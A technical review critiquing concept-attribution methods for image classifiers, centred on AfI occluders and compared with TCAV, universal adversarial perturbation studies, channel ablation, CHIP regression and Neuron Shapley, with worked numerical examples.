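AfI adds up the MMDs from all the middle layers and normalizes the sums to get the final concept scores. The total doesn't show whether a concept matters in early layers, where networks tend to represent textures, or only close to the output.

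### Stripes, aprons and ping-pong balls

Wu and colleagues scored concepts for three ResNet-50 classes: textures for zebras, gender for aprons and race for ping-pong balls. In each of 100 runs, they drew the same number of images for every concept and compared them with a fixed set of random images, then averaged the scores across runs. Banded texture scored as important for zebras. Of the groups tested, women were most strongly associated with aprons, and Asian people with ping-pong balls.

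In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) had already found the same three associations in two other networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They used TCAV, a gradient-based method that trains a linear classifier to separate a concept's activations from those of random images, which gives a direction in activation space. The score is the share of the class's images whose logit for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. Because the methods differ so much, an error in the occluder is unlikely to explain their agreement. Errors in the concept images could, because Wu and colleagues collected theirs using Kim and colleagues' procedure.

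Kim and colleagues also tested for meaningless results, typically by retraining each concept direction 500 times against different random images and rejecting concepts whose scores weren't reliably different from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test rejected "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras. Wu and colleagues show the spread of their scores over the 100 runs but report no comparable test. Scoring random sets of images as if they were concepts would give a baseline.

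Images that show a concept also differ from unrelated images in other ways. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this on ResNet-50. They trained a linear classifier to detect horses, for example, from the network's activations. They then collected pictures without horses that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained another classifier with those pictures labelled as horses. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way, with no true examples, recognized the concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary ones. Background and other correlated features were enough for most of the performance. A large MMD for "striped" could likewise be partly due to fabric or close-up framing. Comparing similar sets of images helps. If the pictures of men and women have similar framing and backgrounds, the difference between their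 scores is better evidence about gender than either score alone.

The results also depend on where the pictures come from. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two labelled collections. A simple method that correlates predictions with labelled concepts ranked grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard highest for "hockey arena" with one collection, and plaything and road highest with the other. TCAV directions for the same concept were nearly unrelated across the collections, with an average similarity of 0.078 on a scale where 1 means identical. Averaging 100 random draws from one collection doesn't reveal this dependence.

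Wu and colleagues describe their ping-pong findings as consistent with *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), which reported that pictures of Asian people *dressed in red* were very often classified as ping-pong balls. A score for "Asian" can't show how much of the association comes from red clothing.

The apron score shows at most that the features suppressed by the apron occluder respond more distinctively to pictures of women than to pictures of men. It does not show whether suppressing them caused the changed predictions, or whether associating aprons with women leads to mistakes. If most people in the training photographs of aprons are women, a network can learn this association and still classify similar photographs correctly.

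ImageNet contains imbalances of this kind. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used automatic face analysis to estimate that 41.6 per cent of faces in the training images appear female, compared with 85 per cent in the miniskirt class and 84 per cent in the gown class. The apron class isn't on their published list of the most skewed classes. The estimates are rough because their gender model correctly classified only 63 per cent of the women with the darkest skin in a separate test set.

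Finding errors requires looking at the network's predictions. For the class "basketball", Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. In the pairs they published, ResNet-101 classified every picture with a Black person as basketball and none of the others. To test aprons the same way, one would take matched photographs of men and women, with and without aprons, and count how often the network misses an apron or predicts one that isn't there.

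## Does the occluder remove the class's features or add misleading ones?

AfI counts a feature as important if the occluder weakens it. This only makes sense if the network stops predicting "zebra" because the features that support "zebra" became weaker. The occluder might instead add something, such as a faint texture that the network associates with another class.

### The argument behind the score

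Wu and colleagues start from the claim that the network assigns an image to class *y* if and only if the features of *y* are more prominent in the image than the features of other classes. They compare *y* with all other classes together because they treat the prediction as a choice between *y* and everything else. It follows that if the network doesn't predict *y*, the features of *y* are less prominent. AfI relies on this inference when it treats the activations under the occluder as important.

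"Less prominent" can mean two things. The claim implies only that the features of *y* are weaker than those of a rival class, but the score requires them to be weaker than they were before occlusion. Suppose the logit is 12 for "zebra" and 9 for "horse" on a photograph.

| What the occluder does | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12 | 9 | zebra |
| weakens zebra features | 8 | 9 | horse |
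| strengthens horse features | 12 | 13 | horse |
| some of both | 10.5 | 11 | horse |

In the third row the network has lost none of its evidence for "zebra", yet the label changes.

A defender of AfI can reply that its objective lowers the class's own logit and contains no term for rival classes, so strengthening horse features does not improve the objective. This makes the third row unlikely as a complete description of what happens, but it leaves two gaps.

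Removing a class's features can raise a rival class's logit as a side effect. Let the zebra logit be 3 · *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the horse logit −*x*₁ + 2 · *x*₂. Subtracting 1 from *x*₁ lowers the zebra logit by 3 and raises the horse logit by 1, so a quarter of the change in the gap between them comes from the horse logit. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack designed to use both effects, lowering the class's logit and raising its rival's. If each input to a linear classifier can change only by a limited amount, the best attack moves each input in the direction given by the sign of the rival's weight minus the class's own weight. Images of one class have different nearest rivals, so Gupta and colleagues replaced the rival's weights with the average over all other classes. They then applied the formula to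 CNNs by ignoring the nonlinear steps. The resulting patterns, computed from the weights without any photographs, changed between a third and a half of predictions on ImageNet.

The other gap is that the class's own logit can fall while all the supporting features stay intact. A logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and some of the weights are negative. Adding an antagonistic feature such as spots would therefore lower the zebra logit without affecting the stripes. AfI's ranking wouldn't show this because it leaves such features out.

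Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, offer a way to measure the first gap. They divided attacked images into small squares, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how much the true class's logit rose and the false class's logit fell. They called that part of the perturbation promotion-dominated if the false class's change was more than twice the true class's, and suppression-dominated if it was less than half. In an attack that made the network classify a badger as a computer, the perturbation in most squares mainly promoted "computer". The result doesn't carry over to AfI, because that attack was designed to produce "computer". But anyone could run the same test on an AfI occluder, with the nearest rival as the false class. The test would not detect added features that count against the true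 class.

### What universal perturbations contain

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case that these patterns add features. They separately fed a network an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two. They kept all 1,000 logits for each input and calculated how closely the logits of the sum correlated with those of each part. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists of logits rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

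They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs. That photograph had the higher correlation in 96 per cent of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues then analysed perturbations. A targeted perturbation pushes images towards one chosen class, here "sea lion", while an untargeted one only has to change the predicted label. The table gives their results for VGG19 on a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot.

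| Added to the lorikeet | Correlation with the image's logits | Correlation with the added pattern's logits | Prediction and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet, 100% |
| untargeted universal pattern | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier, 6% |
| targeted universal pattern | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion, 100% |
| untargeted pattern for this image only | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw, 50% |
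| targeted pattern for this image only | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion, 8% |

With either universal pattern, the network's output looks like its output for the pattern alone, and the lorikeet image has almost no influence on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are themselves features and that images act like noise on top of them. Patterns fitted to a single image, by contrast, only work in combination with that image.

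AfI's occluders are closer to the untargeted universal pattern, since AfI doesn't choose a replacement class. The effect was weaker for untargeted patterns than for targeted ones in all three networks that Zhang and colleagues show. The correlation with the pattern was 0.76 untargeted and 0.91 targeted in ResNet-152, and 0.62 and 0.89 in AlexNet. The effect may be weaker still for AfI, because its objective leaves out rival classes and covers only one class. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted objective subtracts the largest rival logit from the class's own, which they chose so that the optimizer could look for a dominant rival, and their pattern has to work on every class at once. But their correlations come from one example image per network, and Wu and colleagues report no such correlations for their occluders.

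The correlation also does not reflect the size of the logits. In the plots for the lorikeet, the largest logit is above 20 for the clean image, about 4 or 5 with the untargeted pattern, and above 100 with the targeted one. The targeted pattern therefore adds a great deal of evidence for "sea lion". The untargeted pattern removes most of the evidence for "lorikeet" and adds little for any other class, which is why the winning label has a probability of only 6 per cent. This is much closer to what AfI needs, although the fall in the "lorikeet" logit could still come from added features that count against that class.

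Zhang and colleagues also examined a photograph of a pineapple that VGG19 still classified correctly after they added the untargeted pattern. The logits for the combined input had a correlation of 0.96 with those for the image alone and −0.11 with those for the pattern alone. They think it is hard to change the classification of images with especially dominant features. If the same is true of AfI, the training images that are still classified correctly with its occluders, about one in ten, are the ones with the strongest class features.

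#### Where the images end up

The new labels are also evidence, because a pattern that adds the features of one class should tend to move images into that class. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained one untargeted pattern for all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. The pattern lowered the network's accuracy on every class except "bird", as we would expect if it added features that the network uses to recognize birds.

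AfI's occluders seem not to contain the features of one strong rival class. Wu and colleagues say that the wrong labels do not converge. In their published examples for ResNet-50, six occluded photographs from three classes received six different labels: bonnet, paper towel, crab, shark, bull mastiff and curtain.

They also say that the new labels are often far from the original ones, which fits less well with removal. If the occluder only removed features, the network should classify a zebra without stripes as a horse, or as whichever class ranked second on the clean image. One could easily check how often the new label is that second-ranked class. A high share would favour removal, and a low share would suggest that the occluder adds features or disturbs the image's features much more broadly than intended.

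#### Recognizable patterns and dominant features

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined targeted patterns using ten groups of ImageNet classes. When magnified, the patterns contained recognizable dog and cat heads, birds and outlines of cars. The researchers tested random patches of the patterns separately, and the patches that most often produced the target label were the ones that looked most like the target. So the patterns added features of the target class, and these features caused much of their effect.

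A pattern that works on many images can look meaningful to people and still carry little of the information that networks use to recognize the class. Park and colleagues added a perturbation to each training image, labelled the image with the perturbation's target, and trained a new network on the result. The perturbations were the only useful clue to the labels. When each pattern was fitted to a single image, the new network classified 74.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. With universal patterns, which are fitted to many images, it classified 23.2 per cent correctly, where guessing would give about 10. Fitting each universal pattern to images from only one source class, which is nearer to AfI's setting, raised this only to 23.9 per cent.

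*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that untargeted patterns usually show no recognizable content. However, untargeted universal patterns made on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, often resembled buildings mixed with nonsense writing. AfI's occluders could therefore add features even though its objective has no target, but CLIP is a different kind of model from the classifiers that AfI explains.

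In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) used softmax to turn each layer's activations into proportions, then calculated their entropy, which is high when activity is spread evenly and low when a few units dominate. Adding a targeted universal pattern to images changed the entropy little in early layers but lowered it sharply in deep ones, where it was close to the entropy for the pattern fed in alone. Sun and colleagues believe that a few features from the pattern come to dominate the prediction.

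However, their measure can't distinguish adding features from removing them. Suppose four units each have an activation of 3, which gives the maximum entropy of 1.39. Raising one unit to 6 lowers the entropy to 0.53. Leaving that unit at 3 and reducing the other three to 0 gives the same entropy, because softmax depends only on the differences between activations. To tell the two cases apart, one has to look at the activations themselves.

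### Do the occluders affect only their own class?

An occluder that only removed zebra features should have little effect on how the network classifies photographs of violins. The table gives average accuracy on unseen images, including images of the 99 classes each occluder was not meant for.

| Network | Clean | Occluder for the image's own class | Occluder for another class |
|---|---|---|---|
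| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 16.6% | 55.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.9% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | 73.6% | 16.2% | 50.4% |

The occluders clearly damage their own class more than other classes. But the damage to other classes is still 36 to 40 per cent as large, which is a lot for something meant to hide one class's features.

The features that similar classes share must explain some of this spillover, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but the spillover is too large to come from a few similar classes alone. For ResNet-50, accuracy on the other 99 classes falls by 21.7 points from 77.6. Reducing five of those classes to zero accuracy would lower the average by only about 4 points. A fall of 21.7 points would take the complete loss of about 28 classes, or partial losses in many more. Either the important features are very widely shared, or the occluders also interfere with images in general. A breakdown by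 class would help to decide, since harm from shared features should be concentrated among similar classes.

Other work found class-wise patterns to be even less specific. Benz and colleagues trained a separate pattern for each class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report that the patterns are still very effective against other classes, though they give no figures. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang and colleagues trained a pattern on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with no protection for the rest. Accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five classes and 53.7 points on the other 95.

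Zhang and colleagues made the pattern more specific by adding a second part to the objective. Half the images in each training round come from the target classes, and for these the objective rewards a smaller lead over the nearest rival class. The rest come from the other classes, and for these it uses the ordinary training loss, which penalizes the pattern for making the network less confident in its original prediction. The fall on the other classes shrank from 53.7 to 17.3 points, but the fall on the target classes also shrank, from 63.2 to 48.8, because the two aims conflict.

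| | AfI | Class-wise patterns (Benz and colleagues) | *CD-UAP* with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | lower the class's own logit | change predictions for one class | change predictions for chosen classes and keep the others |
| Size of the pattern | penalty on total size, no fixed cap on each value | at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 | at most 10 (CIFAR) or 15 (ImageNet) on the same scale |
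| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR and ImageNet |
| Fall in accuracy on other classes | 18 to 23 points | strong, no figures | 17 points on CIFAR-100, 16 to 20 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet |

AfI has no protective term, yet its spillover is not far from that of the protected patterns. This may be partly because AfI penalizes size throughout and stops once its conditions hold, whereas *CD-UAP*'s algorithm rescales its pattern to the maximum size in every round, even when a smaller pattern would do. The data also differ, and larger photographs with 1,000 possible labels may allow more class-specific patterns. Nobody has compared the objectives using the same network, images and size limit.

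Adding *CD-UAP*'s protective term to AfI would probably reduce general interference, but it would also change what the ranking measures. If the network uses short fur to recognize zebras and also forty other animals, an occluder trained with the term has to leave fur intact, so fur would get a low score. The ranking would then describe what distinguishes zebras from other classes, while the ranking without the term is closer to what the network relies on for zebras overall. Either is reasonable to estimate, and a study should say which one it is estimating.

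### Networks that resist small perturbations

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such patterns by including attacked images in its training data. In Benz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a universal pattern reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9 to 20.9 per cent. A ResNet-18 trained on attacks fitted to individual images scored 83.8 per cent on clean images and 82.6 per cent with a universal pattern. One trained on class-wise patterns scored 93.6 per cent on clean images and 93.0 per cent with a universal pattern.

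Gupta and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They collected perturbations that fooled the network on individual images and found the five directions these perturbations had most in common. Random patterns built from those directions changed 36 per cent of predictions. After adversarial training, the same procedure changed only 1.7 per cent, so the images no longer shared a weakness that could be exploited with one pattern.

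These results raise a difficulty for AfI. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images altered to have low entropy, and the success rate of targeted universal patterns dropped from 71.4 to 0.2 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 2 points. A network can apparently classify images nearly as well without the sensitivities the patterns exploited. The original network may still have used them, but an attack tends to exploit whatever is easiest to disturb, as in the two-image example. AfI's small random rotations and noise impose a much weaker requirement than resistance to attacks.

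AfI has so far been shown only on ordinary networks. On an adversarially trained network, the occluder would have to be larger and might have to hide stripes in a way people could see. Benz and colleagues found that class-wise patterns for such a network were smoother and less repetitive than those for an ordinary one. That would make the occluder easier to interpret, but the scores would explain the adversarially trained network, not the original.

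### Finding out which changes caused the new label

Even if the occluder adds no features of its own, AfI shows only that a neuron's activation fell when the network stopped predicting the class, not that the fall caused the change in prediction. A disturbance to the image passes through thousands of filters, and many of them may have little effect on the class's logit.

Suppose the class's lead over its nearest rival is 2 · stripes − 3 · spots, and a third channel, grass, has no effect on it. The occluder changes all three channels, and the lead falls from 8 to −3.

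| Channel | Clean activation | Occluded activation | AfI's score before scaling | Contribution to the change in the lead | Lead if only this channel is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Grass | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Spots | 0 | 3 | 0 | −9 | 6 |

AfI ranks grass first, although grass had no effect. It gives spots a score of zero, but their appearance accounts for 9 of the 11 points. Only restoring spots to their clean value brings back the original label.

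An experimenter can calculate the fifth column exactly for a real network's last hidden layer. In all three CNNs that Wu and colleagues used, the logits are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so each unit's contribution to the change in the class's lead over its rival is the unit's change in activation multiplied by the difference between its weights for the two classes. Summing these contributions separately for activations that fell and activations that rose would show how much of the lost lead came from removing features and how much from adding them.

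Answering this question for earlier layers requires an experiment. One would store the network's activations for the clean photograph, then run the occluded photograph with selected channels reset to their stored values. If restoring AfI's ten top-ranked channels brings back the original label much more often than restoring ten random channels with similar changes in activation, the ranking has identified changes that affect the label. Restoring only the activations that fell, and in a separate run only those that rose, would test whether the occluder works at that layer mainly by removing features or by adding misleading ones.

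The reverse experiment starts from the clean photograph and inserts the occluded values of the selected channels. The two experiments can disagree when either of two features is enough for the label, like the striped flank and the striped neck. If the occluder suppresses both, restoring one brings the label back, but inserting the occluded values of one into the clean photograph doesn't change the label. Both experiments are therefore worth running, on groups of channels as well as single ones. Both also create combinations of activations that may not occur with any photograph, so a small effect from a single channel is weak evidence.

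A simpler test is to feed the occluder to the network without a photograph. Because AfI subtracts δ, the input should be −δ on a plain background. A high logit for some other class would show that the occluder carries features of its own, but this test can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues trained a "sea lion" pattern for VGG19 on blank white images, the pattern alone gave "sea lion" the highest logit, but adding it to real photographs produced that label only 0.1 per cent of the time. The occluder should therefore also be tested on photographs of many unrelated classes, to see whether it raises the logits of the same classes each time.

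Wu and colleagues report none of these experiments. Until someone runs them, it is safest to read an AfI score as a measure of how strongly a feature responds to an attack on the class. Switching channels off directly on clean photographs would give a separate estimate of which features the class depends on, because it doesn't use the occluder.

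## What can be learned by switching channels or concepts off at random?

Instead of using AfI's occluder, an experimenter can switch off channels inside the network while it processes ordinary photographs. Setting a channel to zero and measuring the effect is called ablation. Ablation doesn't alter the image, so it cannot add misleading patterns to it, and any change in the output comes from the channels the experimenter switched off.

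The simplest version removes one channel at a time. It gave the wrong ranking in the earlier example with two substitute features, but it works better in real networks than that example suggests.

### Removing one channel at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed channels one at a time from AlexNet, an early CNN that they had trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For each channel they set the filter's weights and bias to zero and measured accuracy on 200 validation images per class. Removing a fifth-layer channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than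 half of the layer's channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Each of these is the largest of 365 drops, so some would be large by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of all the layer's channels. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the largest drops were smaller than those from removing single channels, so individual channels carry information about particular classes.

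The study also tested whether activations alone predict the effect of ablation. A simple classifier used the correlations between a channel's activation and the network's probability for each class to predict which class removing the channel would harm most. It was right for only 38 per cent of channels in networks it had not been trained on, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

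Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed channels in groups. They used VGG-16, also trained to recognize the 365 scenes, and measured its accuracy at telling one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50 per cent. They ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone lowered this accuracy on training images, then tested the removal of groups on validation images.

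| Channels in the layer | Accuracy, ski resort against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for other classes. Removing the top 20 channels reduced average accuracy to 53.0 per cent, and keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

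Removing the top 20 channels mostly stopped the network from recognizing ski resorts, so the channels outside the top 20 could not make up for the loss. If two of the channels had been perfect substitutes for each other, each would have scored zero when removed alone and neither would have made the top 20. Both would then have remained after the top 20 were removed, and the network would have kept recognizing ski resorts. The order within the 20 could still be wrong.

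Zhou and colleagues tried to account for such interactions by removing channels greedily. At each step they removed the channel whose loss most reduced the class's accuracy, given the channels already gone. Removing five channels lowered class accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random channels made almost no difference. But a greedy search can start badly, as in the earlier example, where it would begin with *a*₃, the least valuable feature.

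A network's redundancy depends partly on how it was trained. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing single channels became much smaller, while overall accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. Removing channels one at a time would therefore identify few important ones in that layer, even though the network still depends on the layer as a whole.

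### Random gates and a regression

Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, switched off many channels at once and used a regression to work out how much each contributed. Their method places a gate behind every channel of one layer, which either passes the channel's responses on unchanged or replaces them with zeros. All channels in the other layers stay on, and the network's weights don't change.

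For each random pattern, the program first draws the number of open gates, with every number equally likely, and then draws which gates to open. It runs an image through the gated network and records the network's output for each class, along with the pooled response of each channel, which is the channel's average response over all positions after its gate. A closed channel has a pooled response of zero.

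The method then fits one weight per channel, so that the weighted sum of the pooled responses predicts the class output. Let *p*(*x*) be the ordinary network's output for the class on image *x*, and *p*(*x*, *d*) its output under gate pattern *d*. Cui and colleagues seem to use probabilities here, not logits. If *z* is the list of pooled responses for that image and pattern, the weights *w* for the class minimize

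½ · Σ *h*(*d*) · *p*(*x*) · [*w* · *z* − *p*(*x*, *d*)]² + λ · ‖*w*‖₁,

where the sum runs over all images and gate patterns. The squared bracket is the error of the prediction.

The factor *p*(*x*) gives more weight to images that the network confidently assigns to the class. An image with an output of 0.9 counts ninety times as much as one with 0.01. Since the factor depends on the network's output and not on the label, an image of a horse that the network misclassifies as a zebra also contributes to the explanation of the class "zebra".

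The factor *h*(*d*) gives more influence to gate patterns close to the ordinary network:

*h*(*d*) = exp(−number of closed gates / σ²).

A small σ makes the regression describe what happens when very few channels are switched off. A large σ gives patterns with many channels switched off nearly as much influence as patterns with few.

The last term is an l1 penalty, the same measure of size that AfI applies to its occluder. Here it pushes the weights of weak channels to exactly zero, leaving each class with a short list of channels.

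Cui and colleagues solve the problem by keeping two copies of the weights and alternating between them. The first step fits one copy to the data by least squares while pulling it towards the other. The second step moves every weight in the other copy closer to zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if the weight would otherwise cross it. The third step updates a running record of how far the copies differ, which draws them together in the next round.

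The problem is also convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Repeated fits to the same data should therefore predict the output equally well.

The method needs many runs of the network. Cui and colleagues generated 100 perturbed networks for each of the 1.3 million training images in ImageNet, or more than a hundred million across its 1,000 classes. A class with 1,300 images gets 130,000 of these from its own images. That is a tiny sample of the 2^512 possible on-off patterns for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, but the regression has only 512 weights to estimate per class.

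### The redundancy example again

In the earlier example, the class score was 6 · max(*a*₁, *a*₂) + 2 · *a*₃, and removing one feature at a time gave scores of 0, 0 and 2. We can instead put a gate on each feature, give all eight gate patterns equal influence, and fit the weights without a penalty. Like CHIP's formula, this fit has no intercept, so it predicts zero when all the gates are closed. The fitted weights are 3.75 each for *a*₁ and *a*₂, and 2.75 for *a*₃. The redundant pair now ranks first because half of the patterns that close *a*₁ also close *a*₂, and vice versa.

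The fitted scores are not very accurate, though.

| Open gates | Class score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₁ or *a*₂ alone | 6 | 3.75 |
| *a*₃ alone | 2 | 2.75 |
| *a*₁ and *a*₂ | 6 | 7.5 |
| *a*₃ and one substitute | 8 | 6.5 |
| all three | 8 | 10.25 |

Adding an intercept to the regression changes the weights to 3, 3 and 2, which are the Shapley values from the first section. The intercept is 1.5.

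The l1 penalty lowers all three weights by the same amount in this example. With λ = 8 they become 2.75, 2.75 and 1.75. At λ = 22 the weight of *a*₃ reaches zero and the other two are 1, so a strong penalty leaves only the pair that supplies most of the score.

The choice of σ can undo the benefit of random gates. If each additional closed gate more than halves a pattern's influence, *a*₃ gets a larger weight than either substitute. As σ shrinks further, the weights approach 2, 2 and 4. With an intercept, they would approach 0, 0 and 2, the same as the one-at-a-time scores. Only patterns that close both substitutes reveal their importance, and a small σ gives those patterns almost no influence on the regression.

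This matters even more in a real layer. With 512 channels, a typical pattern closes about 256 gates, and its influence is about 0.37 if σ is 16 but about 10^−111 if σ is 1. Cui and colleagues give no value for σ or λ, so readers can't tell how much a pattern can differ from the ordinary network and still affect the regression.

### What a linear fit still hides

A weighted sum can't distinguish features that can replace each other from features that only work together. Suppose the network gave 6 points only when both *a*₁ and *a*₂ were present. A regression with an intercept would again give weights of 3, 3 and 2, and only the intercept would change, from 1.5 to −1.5. Yet removing *a*₁ from the complete set would now lower the score by 6 points instead of leaving it unchanged.

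Adding a term for the product of *a*₁ and *a*₂ would distinguish the two cases, since its weight would be −6 for substitutes and 6 for features that have an effect only together. But 512 channels form 130,816 pairs, about as many as there are gated runs from one class's photographs, so one would have to test selected pairs, perhaps those among the top 20 channels.

CHIP's weights also depend on the scale of the channels, but in the opposite direction to AfI's scores. If a channel's responses were ten times larger and the next layer compensated, its unpenalized CHIP weight would fall to a tenth. The l1 penalty strengthens this dependence because channels with small responses need large weights, which it penalizes more. Multiplying each weight by the channel's average response on the class would make the scores comparable, but it would not restore channels that the penalty had already removed.

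The regression also mixes two sources of variation, because a pooled response changes when a gate closes and also differs between photographs. Suppose zebras are easier to recognize in open grassland. A channel that responds to grass could then receive some weight even if it has no effect on the output, because it is more active in photographs with confident predictions and the linear model doesn't capture all the real reasons for that confidence. Comparing each gated run only with the ungated run on the same photograph would remove this problem.

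Unlike AfI, the method can identify features that count against the class, because its weights can be negative. For example, a channel for spots that made "zebra" less likely should get a negative weight.

### How CHIP performed

Cui and colleagues tested the weights mainly by using them to locate objects. For each photograph, they multiplied each channel of VGG16's last convolutional layer by its class weight, added the channels, and drew a box around the largest bright area of the map. They compared these boxes with boxes people had drawn on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The strongest alternative was Grad-CAM, which computes its channel weights from the gradients of a single image.

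| Method | Localization error, top prediction | Localization error, top five predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CHIP | 51.45% | 40.16% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.47% | 46.35% |
| Gradient map | 61.11% | 51.43% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.01% |

The task requires both the right class and a good box, and VGG16's top prediction is wrong on 30.12 per cent of the images. On the rest, CHIP's box was good enough about 69 per cent of the time, and Grad-CAM's about 62 per cent. So weights learned from a whole dataset located objects better than weights computed for each image.

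This does not show that the weights are more faithful to what the network computes. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly on localization. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, a fish hides near coral. They treat Grad-CAM's emphasis on the background as a mistake, but the comparison can't rule out that the network used the coral.

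They also compared the ten most important channels for each of three classes. Bullfrogs and tree frogs had more of these channels in common than tree frogs and zebras did. We would expect this if the weights reflected real visual features, but listing each class's most active channels would probably give the same result, since the two kinds of frog look alike.

A more direct test would be to close the ten channels with the largest weights and compare how much the class output falls with how much it falls after closing ten random channels. Cui and colleagues do not report such a test, although their gates would make it easy to run.

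### Shapley values for filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the filters of a whole network instead of fitting a linear model. They removed the filters one after another in many random orders, and took each filter's value to be the average drop in performance when it was removed. To value filters for a single class, they measured performance as the network's accuracy on images of that class.

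When Ghorbani and Zou remove a filter, they replace its output with its average over a set of validation images. The filter then carries no information about the photograph, but the later layers' inputs stay closer to their usual levels than they would if the output were set to zero. The value therefore measures the effect of losing the variation in the filter's output across images, whereas CHIP's gates also remove the constant part of that output.

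Shapley values are additive, so a filter's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each measure. The share of images labelled correctly is an average over images, so a filter's value for the whole class is the average of its values for the individual images.

An exact calculation would take far too long for the network they studied, Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its output layer. They used two shortcuts in addition to random sampling:

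- They stop removing filters from an ordering once performance falls below a threshold, and treat the remaining filters' credits as zero. This saves nearly a factor of ten.
- They keep a margin of error for each filter's value and continue sampling only the filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. In a test on a smaller network, this also reduced the number of samples about tenfold.

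The network's accuracy over all classes depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou then looked for filters that mattered to particular classes. They first excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, so their ranking covers filters that matter *especially* to a class and omits general features that the class may depend on just as much. In the examples they show (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), removing the top 40 filters for a class severely damaged the network's ability to recognize it, with little loss of overall accuracy. One critical filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the dumbbell shape and another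 to people with visible arms, probably because people often hold dumbbells in photographs.

They also report that removing filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy on the chosen classes faster than removing them by one-at-a-time scores or response strength. For the carousel class, they compared Shapley values with neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, using 25 images for each method. Removing the top 10 filters left class accuracy at 20 per cent with Shapley values and 64 per cent with conductance. Removing 20 left it at 8 and 40 per cent, respectively.

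The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because the test removes filters and measures accuracy, which is also how the method calculates its scores. But the test is still the relevant one for anyone who wants to know which filters a class needs.

#### Are the attacked filters the important ones?

Ghorbani and Zou's results also offer evidence on AfI's central assumption that a successful attack reveals the features a class depends on. They attacked each image separately to make Inception-v3 predict a randomly chosen class. They then recalculated the filters' Shapley values, measuring performance as the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 74 to 67 per cent. This attack depended on filters that the network could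 largely do without, although a new attack designed for the altered network could still succeed.

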